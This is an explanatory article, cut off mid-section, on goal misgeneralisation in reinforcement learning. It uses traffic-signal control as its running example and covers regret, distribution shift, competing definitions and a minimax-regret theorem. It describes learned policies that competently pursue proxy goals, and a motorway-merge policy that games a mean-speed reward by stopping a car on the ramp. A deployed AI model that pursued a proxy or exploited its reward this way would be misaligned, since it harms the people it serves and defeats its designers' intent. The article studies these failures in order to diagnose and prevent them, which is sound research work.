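# Goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning when demand or traffic conditions change

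## Policies, rewards and changing traffic demand

Reinforcement learning produces a control rule, called a policy, by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical score after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers have used the method to play video games, control robots and, since the early 2000s, operate traffic lights. A policy can work well in the traffic it was trained on but badly in other traffic. Sometimes it is just less effective. In other cases, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation, it still competently pursues something other than what its designers wanted. A single traffic signal can illustrate most of the concepts needed to tell these cases apart.

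### One signal as a learning problem

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a simulated four-way intersection. In each direction, the main street has two through lanes and a left-turn lane, and the cross street has one through lane and a left-turn lane. The simulation leaves out right turns, so eight movements need a green light, and each has its own signal phase.

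At every decision the controller receives the *state*, a list of numbers giving the vehicle count in each of the ten approach lanes and the seconds each phase has been green so far (zero for phases at red). The *action* is the choice of which two compatible phases to run next, where compatible phases are those whose traffic does not conflict. There are eight such pairs. The program blocks any pair that the signal rules forbid at that moment, because a green must last a minimum time and be followed by a yellow and a short all-red.

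Then comes the *reward*. Kwesiga and colleagues use the negative of total delay, scaled:

r = −Σ (d_v / d_max)

Here d_v is the delay of vehicle v, meaning its extra travel time compared with driving through unhindered. The sum runs over all vehicles on the approaches, and d_max is a constant, 300 seconds in their study. If three vehicles have lost 30, 60 and 90 seconds, the reward is −(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = −0.6. With no delay, the reward is zero, its maximum. Each vehicle adds its own term, so a busy movement counts more than a quiet one, and a policy that keeps a lone left-turning driver waiting may well be getting the highest reward available.

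Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

This study uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a reward a hundred decisions away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The difference between reward and return matters at a traffic light because a phase change that adds delay now may save much more over the following minutes. The yellow and all-red together take 3 to 6 seconds, according to *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019).

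The *policy* maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. In current work it is nearly always a neural network, whose weights change during training. Kwesiga and colleagues trained theirs on 5,000 simulated hours of traffic. The weights are normally frozen for testing and deployment, and from then on the reward function plays no part in what the signal does. The controller applies whatever rule it learned in training, without calculating total delay or searching for ways to reduce it. Designers hope that this rule also keeps delay low in traffic that the simulator never produced.

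### Two common training algorithms

Two algorithms are common in the traffic literature. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced one of them, the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network takes in the state and estimates, for each action, the return from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The controller picks the action with the highest estimate, except that during training it sometimes picks at random to try alternatives. Each update moves the estimate for the chosen action closer to the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state.

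Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO uses an *actor*, which gives the probability of each action, and a *critic*, which estimates the return to expect from the current state, V(s). In the simplest version, which Kwesiga and colleagues use, training compares r + γV(s′), where s′ is the state that followed, with V(s). If r + γV(s′) is larger, the action turned out better than the critic estimated, and the actor makes it more likely; if it is smaller, the actor makes the action less likely. PPO also removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, often 20%, in the favoured direction during one round of updates. This makes training steadier, but as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, it only discourages large updates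 and does not guarantee safety.

Both algorithms learn to estimate future delay, and that estimate is partly a forecast of how many vehicles will arrive over the next few minutes and from where. They learn this forecast from the traffic in the simulator, and it shapes the policy even though nobody specified it.

### Configurations and regret

To describe changing conditions, we can treat an intersection as a family of environments, each specified by a value of the parameter θ. For a traffic signal, θ could include the hourly volume of each movement, the lane layout and the length of the simulated period. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set out this formalism in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and call it a contextual Markov decision process. Their θ, which they call the context, can change only between episodes and can affect everything about the environment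 except the set of available actions. Here, a *configuration* is one setting of θ.

Training draws configurations from the *training distribution*, while deployment draws them from a different one, the *deployment distribution*. Standard training maximises the average return over the training distribution, so a configuration that makes up 1% of training has a 1% weight in the average. In traffic work the training distribution is often very narrow. Pei, Borger and Kosay (2025) observe in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* that learned controllers are typically optimised for average performance under a few nominal demand patterns, where a demand pattern is the number of vehicles per hour that want to make each movement.

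Kirk and colleagues use the term "generalisation gap" for a policy's average return in training minus its average return in testing, but they warn against relying on it to score a policy in a new configuration. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, and the test configurations may simply be harder. The second problem is serious in traffic, because heavier demand means more delay whatever policy controls the signal.

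*Regret* deals with it by comparing the policy with the best that anyone could do in the same configuration. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it as

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in configuration θ and the maximum runs over all policies π′. (The letter G, which stood for the return above, stands for regret in their notation.) Some invented figures show why this is worth the trouble. Say that in light traffic the best possible policy would hold average delay to 20 seconds and the trained one manages 22, while in heavy traffic the figures are 55 and 60. Delay has gone up by 38 seconds. Regret, counted in seconds of average delay, has gone from 2 to 5. Nearly all of the increase comes from the traffic and hardly any from the policy.

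Nobody knows the best possible policy for a realistic intersection, so a traffic study usually can't measure regret directly. It can, however, run a rival controller on the same demand. If the rival averages 50 seconds and the learned policy 60, regret is at least 10 seconds. If they tie, regret could still be large, since both may be poor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also first define regret for a policy that can observe θ, whereas a traffic signal detects vehicles in lanes, not the hourly demand behind them. When two configurations look the same to the signal's detectors but need different timings, no single policy can be best in both, so some regret is unavoidable.

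### What changes when traffic changes

Total volume is the most familiar variable, and it matters most in the middle of the range. Kwesiga and colleagues kept their demand patterns between roughly half of the intersection's capacity and slightly above capacity. They did so because minimum green times largely dictate the signal below that range, and well above capacity most phases run to their maximum under any responsive controller. The split between movements can change even if the total stays the same, as when a closed road turns a through flow into a left-turning one. Arrival timing can also change. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) treats the move from weekday to weekend as the largest natural shift in its sensor data, with lower peaks at different hours and more irregular arrivals. Layout differs between intersections and sometimes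 changes at one intersection over time. This is a different sort of problem for many neural networks, because adding a lane changes the length of the input list. Drivers also accelerate, keep their distance and choose their routes differently from place to place and in bad weather.

Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, classify the consequences using terms from statistics. *Covariate shift* means that the inputs change while the right response to each input stays the same. For example, a signal controller trained only on queues of up to ten vehicles might face queues of thirty. Its training does not conflict with the right response to these longer queues, but includes no examples of them. Taschin and colleagues regard more training data as the remedy, where it can be obtained.

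*Concept shift* is the harder case, because the inputs may look familiar while the relation between input and outcome has changed. For example, six vehicles might be waiting on the northbound approach and six on the eastbound. In the morning peak used for training, a long platoon usually followed from the south, so holding the green for northbound traffic was a good choice. On the evening of a concert, the counts are the same but the platoon comes from the west, so it is better to give eastbound traffic the green. The probability of each next state, given the present state and action, has changed, and the values the network learned are out of date. More data from the morning peak would not help. Data from concert evenings would help only as far as the controller can distinguish the two situations, for instance from the recent history of arrivals or from a clock.

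Much of this concept shift comes from what the state leaves out. If the state had included the true arrival rates, the concert would have been just another unfamiliar input. Traffic controllers rarely have those rates, so a change in demand tends to cause both shifts together. New arrival rates produce queue counts outside the training range and also change what follows the counts inside it. For this reason, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) separates demand shifts from sensor noise, which corrupts the readings but does not change the traffic. The states a policy encounters in training also depend on its own decisions as well as on demand, as Wang, Abdulhai and Sanner (2022) note in *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control*. A few poor choices under new demand can therefore create queues that are even further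 from those seen in training.

### The conventional rivals

Studies compare learned controllers with different baselines. One is *fixed-time* control, which repeats the same sequence with the same green times every cycle. Engineers set the timings from historical counts, and most such signals hold several plans for different periods of the day, according to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). Fixed-time control needs no detectors and makes neighbouring signals easy to coordinate, but it cannot respond to a surge that engineers did not plan for.

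*Actuated* control uses detectors in the road. Once a green has run its minimum time, it continues while vehicles keep arriving. In the terms of FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, it "gaps out" when no vehicle has arrived for a set interval, or "maxes out" at a preset limit if traffic is continuous and someone is waiting elsewhere. A fully actuated signal does this for every movement and skips phases that nobody has requested, while a semi-actuated one has detectors only for the minor movements and otherwise rests on green for the main road. The method adapts from cycle to cycle but responds mainly to traffic on the approach that has the green, so Wang and colleagues call it relatively myopic. Kwesiga and colleagues describe it as the prevailing practice and criticise much of the research for comparing learned controllers only with fixed-time plans, which are considerably easier to beat.

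*Max-pressure* control comes from the theory of radio networks. For each movement, it takes the queue waiting to go and subtracts the queues on the road ahead, each weighted by the share of traffic that turns into it. As Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, the controller multiplies each difference by the rate at which the movement can discharge, adds up the results for the movements in each phase, and gives green to the phase with the largest total. Suppose 12 vehicles are waiting to go north, where 10 are already queuing at the next signal, and 8 are waiting to go east, where 1 is queuing. With equal discharge rates, the pressures are 2 and 7, so east gets the green despite its shorter queue.

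Max-pressure control has been proven to keep the long-run average queue finite at every level of demand strictly within the network's capacity, without knowing the arrival rates. No learned policy in common use has a comparable guarantee, which makes max-pressure an interesting alternative. The proof assumes that roads can store unlimited queues, that each turning movement has its own queue and that turning shares stay constant. Al Asif and colleagues describe how real streets break these assumptions. The theorem also does not guarantee low delay, because a finite queue can still be long.

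All three methods depend to some extent on past demand, because fixed-time plans and actuated limits come from historical counts and max-pressure needs turning shares. It therefore matters whether a study retunes the conventional controller for the new traffic. Kwesiga and colleagues optimised the actuated settings for each test pattern but left their learned policies unchanged, which made the comparison a demanding one for the learned policies.

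Suppose demand shifts and average delay rises by a third at a traffic signal controlled by a learned policy. The new traffic may be harder for any controller. The policy may be facing queue counts it did not encounter in training, or acting on a forecast of arrivals that no longer holds. Or it may be skilfully pursuing something that accompanied low delay in training but no longer does. The delay figure could be the same in every case, so finding the cause requires other evidence.

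## Telling a wrong goal from lost performance

The difference between a wrong goal and lost performance is easier to see in a simulated agent that visits coloured spheres than in a traffic signal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) examined this agent, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The agent has to visit the spheres in an order that changes at random between episodes. It earns a positive reward for reaching the right next sphere and a negative reward for reaching a wrong one, and it can observe the rewards it has received so far. In training, a programmed partner sometimes visited the spheres in the right order and then dropped out partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order once the partner had gone.

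Shah and colleagues then changed the agent's surroundings. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent when they flipped its view vertically. When its partner always headed for a wrong sphere, the agent kept its skills. It steered around obstacles and stayed with the partner, but collected repeated penalties and scored far below a random policy. The reward function did not cause this, because it had never rewarded the agent for following anyone.

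The flipped view produced a *capability failure*, in which a policy stops acting competently towards any goal. The misleading partner produced *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent stayed competent but acted as if pursuing a *proxy goal*, "follow the partner", which had required nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal during training. Both changes lowered the score, so telling the two failures apart requires a definition of competent action towards a goal. Researchers have proposed two main definitions.

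### Agents and devices

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on a distinction from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018). A system is a *device* when described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when described by the function it optimises. This distinction draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people predict some systems from their mechanism and others by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. Any system can be described either way, but one description may be much simpler. For example, the network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers when described as a device, but it can be described as an agent just by saying that it is trying to win at Go.

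Langosco and colleagues turn this into a comparison of two probabilities. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a policy encountered and did in one episode. Then

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over candidate reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed policies d

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ, and p(τ | d) is the probability that the fixed policy d would. The weights η(R) and η(d) are priors, meaning how plausible each candidate is before observing the behaviour. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ) on average over its trajectories there. Ranking the candidate goals by p(τ | R) η(R) shows which one the policy appears to pursue.

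Devices don't always win, even though some fixed policy reproduces any behaviour exactly, because each sum averages over all its candidates. Orseau and colleagues' experiments had four possible goals, each a coloured balloon in a small grid, and about 10¹⁴ possible reaction tables. Any one table starts with a tiny weight, although the weights of tables that agree on the situations actually encountered add together. An object that went straight to a balloon was classified as an agent. An object that took 66 steps where 36 would have done was also classified as an agent, so competence here need not be perfect. An object that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device.

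Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They imagined a policy that had learned to reach a goal in a fixed position, and scripted how it might behave when conditions change. The candidate goals were every accessible square, plus the true goal wherever it was. In the results below, a lower −log p means the description predicts the behaviour better, and the last column is calculated with equal prior weight on agents and devices.

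| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The wandering policy, which is the capability failure, moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the one path it has memorised, which it then follows. The calculation clearly separates it from the misgeneralising policy in the second row. The definition also requires low reward because the calculation does not separate the misgeneralising policy from the robust one in the last row. Neither description predicts the wandering policy well (72 and 69), and it is labelled a "device" only because that description predicts it slightly better.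 Orseau and colleagues got much the same result for an object moving purely at random, with a 0.08 probability of being an agent.

Langosco and colleagues wrote the trajectories for this check themselves instead of recording them from trained networks, so it shows only that the calculation can sort clear cases when the right goal is among the candidates. In the same study, they also trained networks on video games such as CoinRun, but they judged those networks' goals by looking at behaviour.

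### Whether the policy could have done better

A policy may head for the wrong place because it cannot reach the right one. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this would still count as goal misgeneralisation, provided the policy looks purposeful. Shah and colleagues think it should not, so they add the condition that the model must have the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the new setting.

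They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if an adjustment that is small compared with learning the task from scratch, such as further training on a little data, makes it perform the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with* a goal if it already achieves that goal well without adjustment. Goal misgeneralisation means the model is capable of the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another.

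Shah and colleagues give a toy example of an assistant that books flights by weighting cost, the number of stops and flying at night. The user's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant infers 1, −5 and 2 from a couple of past bookings, which both sets of weights explain equally well. It then chooses an expensive night flight. Tuning the assistant means editing its three weights. Since they could be changed to match the user's, the assistant is capable of booking what the user wants, and its mistake is a wrong goal. It is not capable of picking the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its three features measures that.

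A neural network has no such numbers, so the test depends on how much tuning counts as quick. If enough tuning is allowed, nearly any network counts as capable of nearly anything. Shah and colleagues call the definition provisional, and they report no tuning run for the sphere-visiting agent. They rely on the skills it visibly kept, such as getting around obstacles. This seems reasonable for that agent, since visiting spheres in the right order takes the same navigation as visiting them in the wrong one. The tuning experiment would be needed where the intended goal might require skills the agent hasn't shown.

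Later work has mostly kept the distinction between capability and goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a formal treatment, reserves the term goal misgeneralisation for agents that remain robustly capable. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the distinction as a sensible description of behaviour, but adds that one fault can cause both kinds of error. Some agents plan by proposing targets and estimating whether they can reach them. If the estimates are wrong, the agent misjudges its own abilities and also favours targets it should have rejected. Repairing the estimates reduces both errors.

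### A constructed junction

The numbers in this example are invented. Two streets cross, and each can discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour while its light is green. Yellow and all-red periods take up 10% of the time. The signal rules guarantee the east–west street a green light for at least 30% of the time, and the trained policy gives the remaining 60% to the north–south street. North–south can therefore discharge 1,080 vehicles an hour and east–west 540. In training, demand was 900 vehicles an hour on north–south and 300 on east–west, so both streets could handle all their traffic.

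Demand then swaps to 300 vehicles an hour north–south and 900 east–west, but the policy's timing stays the same. Only 540 of the 900 east–west vehicles get through each hour, so that queue grows by 360 vehicles an hour. All of this growth is avoidable. Serving all the traffic would take half the hour for east–west and a sixth for north–south, or 67% in total, and 90% is available.

The policy is clearly doing badly, but the figure of 360 fits at least three explanations. The policy may act as if its goal were to keep the north–south queue short, which in training was a good way to keep total delay down. It would then give north–south all the green time that the rules allow. Or it may have learned a fixed timing of 60% and 30%, which it repeats regardless of the detector readings. Or, because east–west queues this long never occurred in training, the network's outputs could be close to arbitrary,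 and the light might switch erratically while happening to give east–west 30% of the hour.

Telling the explanations apart requires observing the signal, preferably in a situation where they predict different behaviour. If engineers lowered the east–west guarantee from 30% to 20%, a policy that favours a short north–south queue would give the extra green time to north–south traffic, and the east–west queue would grow by 540 vehicles an hour. A memorised timing would stay the same, and a policy that could not handle the new conditions would not be expected to change in a consistent direction.

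The two definitions can disagree about the memorised timing. A fixed cycle is about as simple as a device can be, so it is probably not goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition. But it keeps the north–south queue short, so its behaviour is consistent with that goal in Shah and colleagues' sense. If a little tuning would change the split, the policy also passes their capability test and would seem to count as goal misgeneralisation. This is open to argument, because Shah and colleagues ask that the attributed goal be a non-trivial task. The disagreement matters less to an engineer than the prediction about the 20% guarantee.

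Suppose demand under the original policy rises to 1,400 vehicles an hour north–south and 700 east–west, a total of 2,100. With green available for 90% of the time, at most 1,620 vehicles can leave each hour, so any controller falls behind by at least 480 an hour. The 60–30 timing leaves 320 an hour unserved north–south and 160 east–west, which adds up to this minimum of 480.

| Demand (north–south, east–west) | Queue growth per hour under the policy | Lowest possible growth | Avoidable growth |
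|---|---|---|---|
| 900, 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300, 900 | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| 1,400, 700 | 480 | 480 | 0 |

Avoidable growth serves as regret here, and it is zero in the last row even though the queue grows fastest there. The policy's goal also can't be inferred from its performance at the overloaded junction, because the queue grows by the same 480 under any timing that wastes no green. A policy that aims to reduce only the north–south queue would do as well as one that aims to reduce delay for everybody. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a configuration *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy goal lowers performance on the intended goal. The swapped demand fits this description, but the overload does not.

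### When the reward is wrong

In every case so far, the reward function correctly measured what the designers wanted. A policy can also behave badly because the reward function measures this incorrectly, which is called *reward misspecification*. The best-known traffic example involves cars joining a motorway.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used a simulator in which most cars follow a standard model of human driving. A learned policy controls the acceleration of a car on a ramp joining a motorway, based on its own position and speed and those of its neighbours. The designers want short journey times and use the mean speed of all vehicles as a proxy reward. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, slowing the motorway traffic a little, while policies with larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. The motorway traffic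 then never has to slow down, and because it greatly outnumbers the cars on the ramp, mean speed rises. Mean journey time also rises, because the cars on the ramp are stuck there.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ran the same case again and found cars waiting indefinitely on ramps. They scored policies by the negative of total commute time. A policy modelled on ordinary human driving scored −2,280, while one trained on mean speed scored −57,380, about 25 times worse. A policy trained directly on commute time scored −930. Mean speed had looked like a sensible choice before training because human drivers hardly ever stop for good on a ramp, so among them higher speeds go with shorter journeys.

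The stopped car and the agent with the misleading partner are both competent, but do something nobody wanted. The stopped car scores very well on its training reward, whereas the sphere-visiting agent was collecting penalties on its own. Anyone who still has the reward function can therefore check which kind of failure has occurred by computing the reward in the new conditions. At the constructed junction, a policy that starves the east–west street would score badly on a reward that counts every vehicle's delay, as Kwesiga and colleagues' reward does. If the reward counted only north–south vehicles, the same policy would score well, and the engineers would need to fix the reward before worrying about what the policy had learned.

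More varied traffic in training may correct a policy that learned a proxy goal, but it would not move the car off the ramp, because the reward favours stopping there. Pan and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues use the term "proxy reward" for a flawed reward function that the designers wrote. A proxy goal is instead something the policy learns in training even though the designers wrote the right reward function.

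### Objections to attributing goals

Several goals usually fit the same behaviour. The policy at the junction might favour the north–south street, whichever street was busier in training, or the light that has been green the longest. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this about their own experiments and say it is enough to show that a plausible proxy exists. Shah and colleagues allow for it in their definition, which makes goals relative to a setting and lets a model have many.

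Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take the objection much further. Suppose a mouse in a maze runs to some cheese. It might want this piece or any piece, to eat it now or save it for later, or just to stop being hungry. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and they see no general way to tell the longer description from the shorter one. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a measurement shows how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property the system has on its own.

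We can say that a policy is competently pursuing an unintended goal without settling exactly what that goal is. For example, the agent that follows a bad partner into penalties is not pursuing the intended goal under any of the finer descriptions of its goal. Those descriptions do matter for predicting what the policy will do next or choosing training data that will correct it, and only configurations in which they imply different behaviour can help with either task.

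Any behaviour is optimal for a reward function that rewards exactly that behaviour, so without some restriction everything has a goal. Researchers avoid this by asking how much assuming a goal helps predict behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much better one predicts a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, at whatever level of skill fits best, than by guessing at random. A mouse that chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares the probability of getting a policy by drawing a random reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it, with the probability of getting it by drawing policies directly. These scores need careful interpretation,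 because MacDermott and colleagues' measure also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, whose behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

The choice of priors is a more serious difficulty for the agent–device calculation, though it affects some verdicts more than others. The wandering policy's probability of being an agent is 0.0674, or odds of about 14 to 1 against, so an observer who began by thinking agents 20 times as likely as devices would reach the opposite verdict. To overturn the probability of 0.9999 for the misgeneralising policy, an observer would have to begin by thinking devices about 10,000 times as likely as agents.

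The choice of candidate devices and agents matters more. In the gridworld, a device can use only the kind of square in front of it, while an agent has access to its row and column. If devices also had access to their position, one of them would be a table giving the correct step towards the old goal from every square. That table would predict the misgeneralising policy perfectly, and the agent description would remain more probable only because the table has a small prior weight. Orseau and colleagues consider the extreme case in which a device may be any computer program. Some programs contain a general-purpose optimiser, so redescribing an agent as a device then needs at most a fixed amount of extra code. They acknowledge that the resulting probability is subjective.

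It is hard to tell whether a traffic signal has a goal or only reacts, because the two descriptions can be about equally simple. Dennett's borderline example is the thermostat, which can be described as "if it is too cold, heat" or "keep the temperature near the setting". A two-phase signal is similar. At the constructed junction, the reaction "hold the north–south green until the rules force a change" and the goal "keep the north–south queue short" produce the same lights. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. A signal with eight phases and ten lane counts is already a far larger environment than their grid.

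Networks of signals add a further problem, since Langosco and colleagues say that systems with several agents do not fit naturally into the split between agents and devices. Rajcic and Søgaard explain why with two mice after one piece of cheese. If one mouse turns away, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell. Telling which requires a model of what it expects the other mouse to do, which in turn depends on what the other expects of it. The computation needed by the available methods grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Similarly, on a road with a learned policy at every junction, a signal that keeps holding vehicles back might seem to favour the side street when it is actually doing so because its neighbour releases traffic too slowly. It is also unclear whether the goal would belong to the one signal or to the whole road.

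A common reply to the philosophical objections is that a policy can be said to have a goal without a goal existing inside the network. Shah and colleagues state that their definition assumes neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues do not claim that their agents search internally for ways to achieve an objective. Saying that a policy has the goal of keeping one queue short means that this description predicts what the policy will do in new traffic, so the claim is false if the predictions fail.

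Identifying a goal by looking inside the network instead is hard. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Raw weights are a crude thing to read, so this is weak evidence about how better tools would do, but it does suggest that a goal need not be stored anywhere obvious in the network. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept goals as a practical heuristic, provided that researchers state the assumptions of their framework. They recommend simulating a system under varied constraints and watching what it does, much as a cautious traffic engineer would.

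### Why competence can make things worse

Langosco and colleagues argue that telling a wrong goal from lost skill is worth the effort, because a policy that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while a capability failure risks only accidents. The sphere-visiting agent is a small-scale example. It needed skill to get a large negative score, since standing still or moving at random would usually have earned it a reward of 0 or 1.

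The constructed junction behaves the same way. Suppose the demand is swapped, to 300 vehicles an hour north–south and 900 east–west, and a policy that picks a street at random replaces the trained one, so that each street gets 45% of the time. East–west can then discharge 810 vehicles an hour, so its queue grows by 90 an hour. Under the policy that keeps the north–south queue short, the east–west queue grows by 360 an hour. Without the guaranteed 30% of the time, a policy that pursued this goal perfectly would never give east–west a green, and its queue would grow by the full 900 an hour.

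A competent policy with a wrong goal can be worse than an incompetent one, but the argument doesn't show that it always is. Under the original demand of 900 and 300, the random controller lets the north–south queue grow by 90 vehicles an hour, while the trained policy serves everyone. Accidents caused by a failing traffic light can also be serious. How much harm a wrong goal does depends on how much it differs from the intended one and how much freedom the policy has to pursue it. At this junction, a minimum green time reduces the number of stranded vehicles from 900 an hour to 360.

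## Theory: when training cannot rule out a wrong goal

At the constructed junction, a policy that kept only the north–south queue short served every vehicle during training, and its fault appeared only when demand swapped. Theory can partly explain when training fails to rule out such a policy, and suggests how to choose training configurations that would expose it.

### Conditions for goal misgeneralisation

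Langosco and colleagues identify two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in new configurations. Otherwise, learning algorithms tend to memorise action sequences that break down elsewhere, which is a capability failure. Second, there must be a proxy goal that matches the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. The policy scored highly in training, so whatever goal it seems to pursue must have correlated with reward there.

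Both conditions are easy to meet. Suppose a signal trains on hundreds of demand patterns, from very light to very heavy, but north–south traffic is always the heavier flow. The policy would learn to handle queues of many lengths, and keeping the north–south queue short would still be a good way to reduce total delay. Training on more patterns of this kind would make the policy more skilful, but it would not separate the goal of reducing total delay from the goal of keeping the north–south queue short.

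Meeting the conditions doesn't make misgeneralisation certain, because the intended goal fits the training data at least as well as the proxy does. Which one a network learns depends on *inductive biases*, the tendencies of the network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to be easier to learn if it depends on simpler features, or if it is denser, meaning it gives feedback more often. They compare this with human evolution, which selects for descendants but has produced people who care more about food or love. At a junction, the length of one queue is simpler than the delay of every vehicle, so it is a plausible proxy, though a controller might not learn it.

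Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested which object features agents learn to prefer. They used PPO to train 108 agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. The agents' choices were orderly even though training had never involved choosing between objects. When Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents trained to reach one object and then another kept a preference for features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents developed a much weaker preference for the second object's new features.

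Something similar might happen to a signal controller trained on one demand pattern and then fine-tuned on another, but a maze experiment cannot establish that. Brown and Young used one type of network and one algorithm, and trained each agent only once. Their agents preferred shape, whereas Langosco and colleagues found that an agent in a similar maze usually followed colour.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical theory which predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. (Regret, as before, is the gap between a policy's return and the best achievable in the same configuration.) In a grid world, sharp drops in regret coincided with rises in the paper's measure of complexity. If a proxy goal calls for a simpler policy than the intended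 goal does, training may therefore reach the proxy first. Whether it then moves on depends on how much reward the policy still loses by pursuing the proxy.

### What a high average return permits

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalise this as a theorem by sorting configurations according to whether pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the return on the intended goal. In a *non-distinguishing* configuration, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there cannot discourage pursuing the proxy. In a *C-distinguishing* configuration, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best return on the intended goal by more than C. The definition requires only one such policy because another might do well by luck. For example, a mouse heading for a corner might run into the cheese on its way.

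Let returns range from 0 to 1. In training, a share α of configurations is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the share rises to β. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Real training stops before it finds the best possible policy, so the theorem concerns any policy whose average return in training is within some margin ε of the best:

V(π; training) ≥ max V(π′; training) − ε

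Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and has

V(π; deployment) < max V(π′; deployment) − βC

Suppose that demand is swapped in 1% of a signal's training hours (α = 0.01) and that training gets within ε = 0.02 of the best average return. After deployment, demand is swapped 90% of the time (β = 0.9), and favouring the north–south street during those hours lowers the return by more than C = 0.5. Under the theorem, a policy can pursue the proxy and fall more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 below the best average return in deployment, even though it was at most 0.01 below the best in training, which is within the 0.02 margin.

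The proof constructs a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every configuration. In non-distinguishing configurations, this policy loses nothing on the intended goal. In distinguishing configurations, it is chosen to lose more than C, but it can lose at most 1 because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of configurations, so its average loss exceeds βC.

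The same calculation shows how distinguishing configurations help. A policy within ε of the best training average can lose at most ε/α, on average, in the distinguishing configurations it trained on. With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.01, this limit is 2, which rules out nothing. Raising α to 0.1 lowers the limit to 0.2. Training for longer can also lower it by reducing ε.

### Limiting the worst regret

The alternative is to train for the lowest worst-case regret instead of the highest average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this objective *minimax expected regret*:

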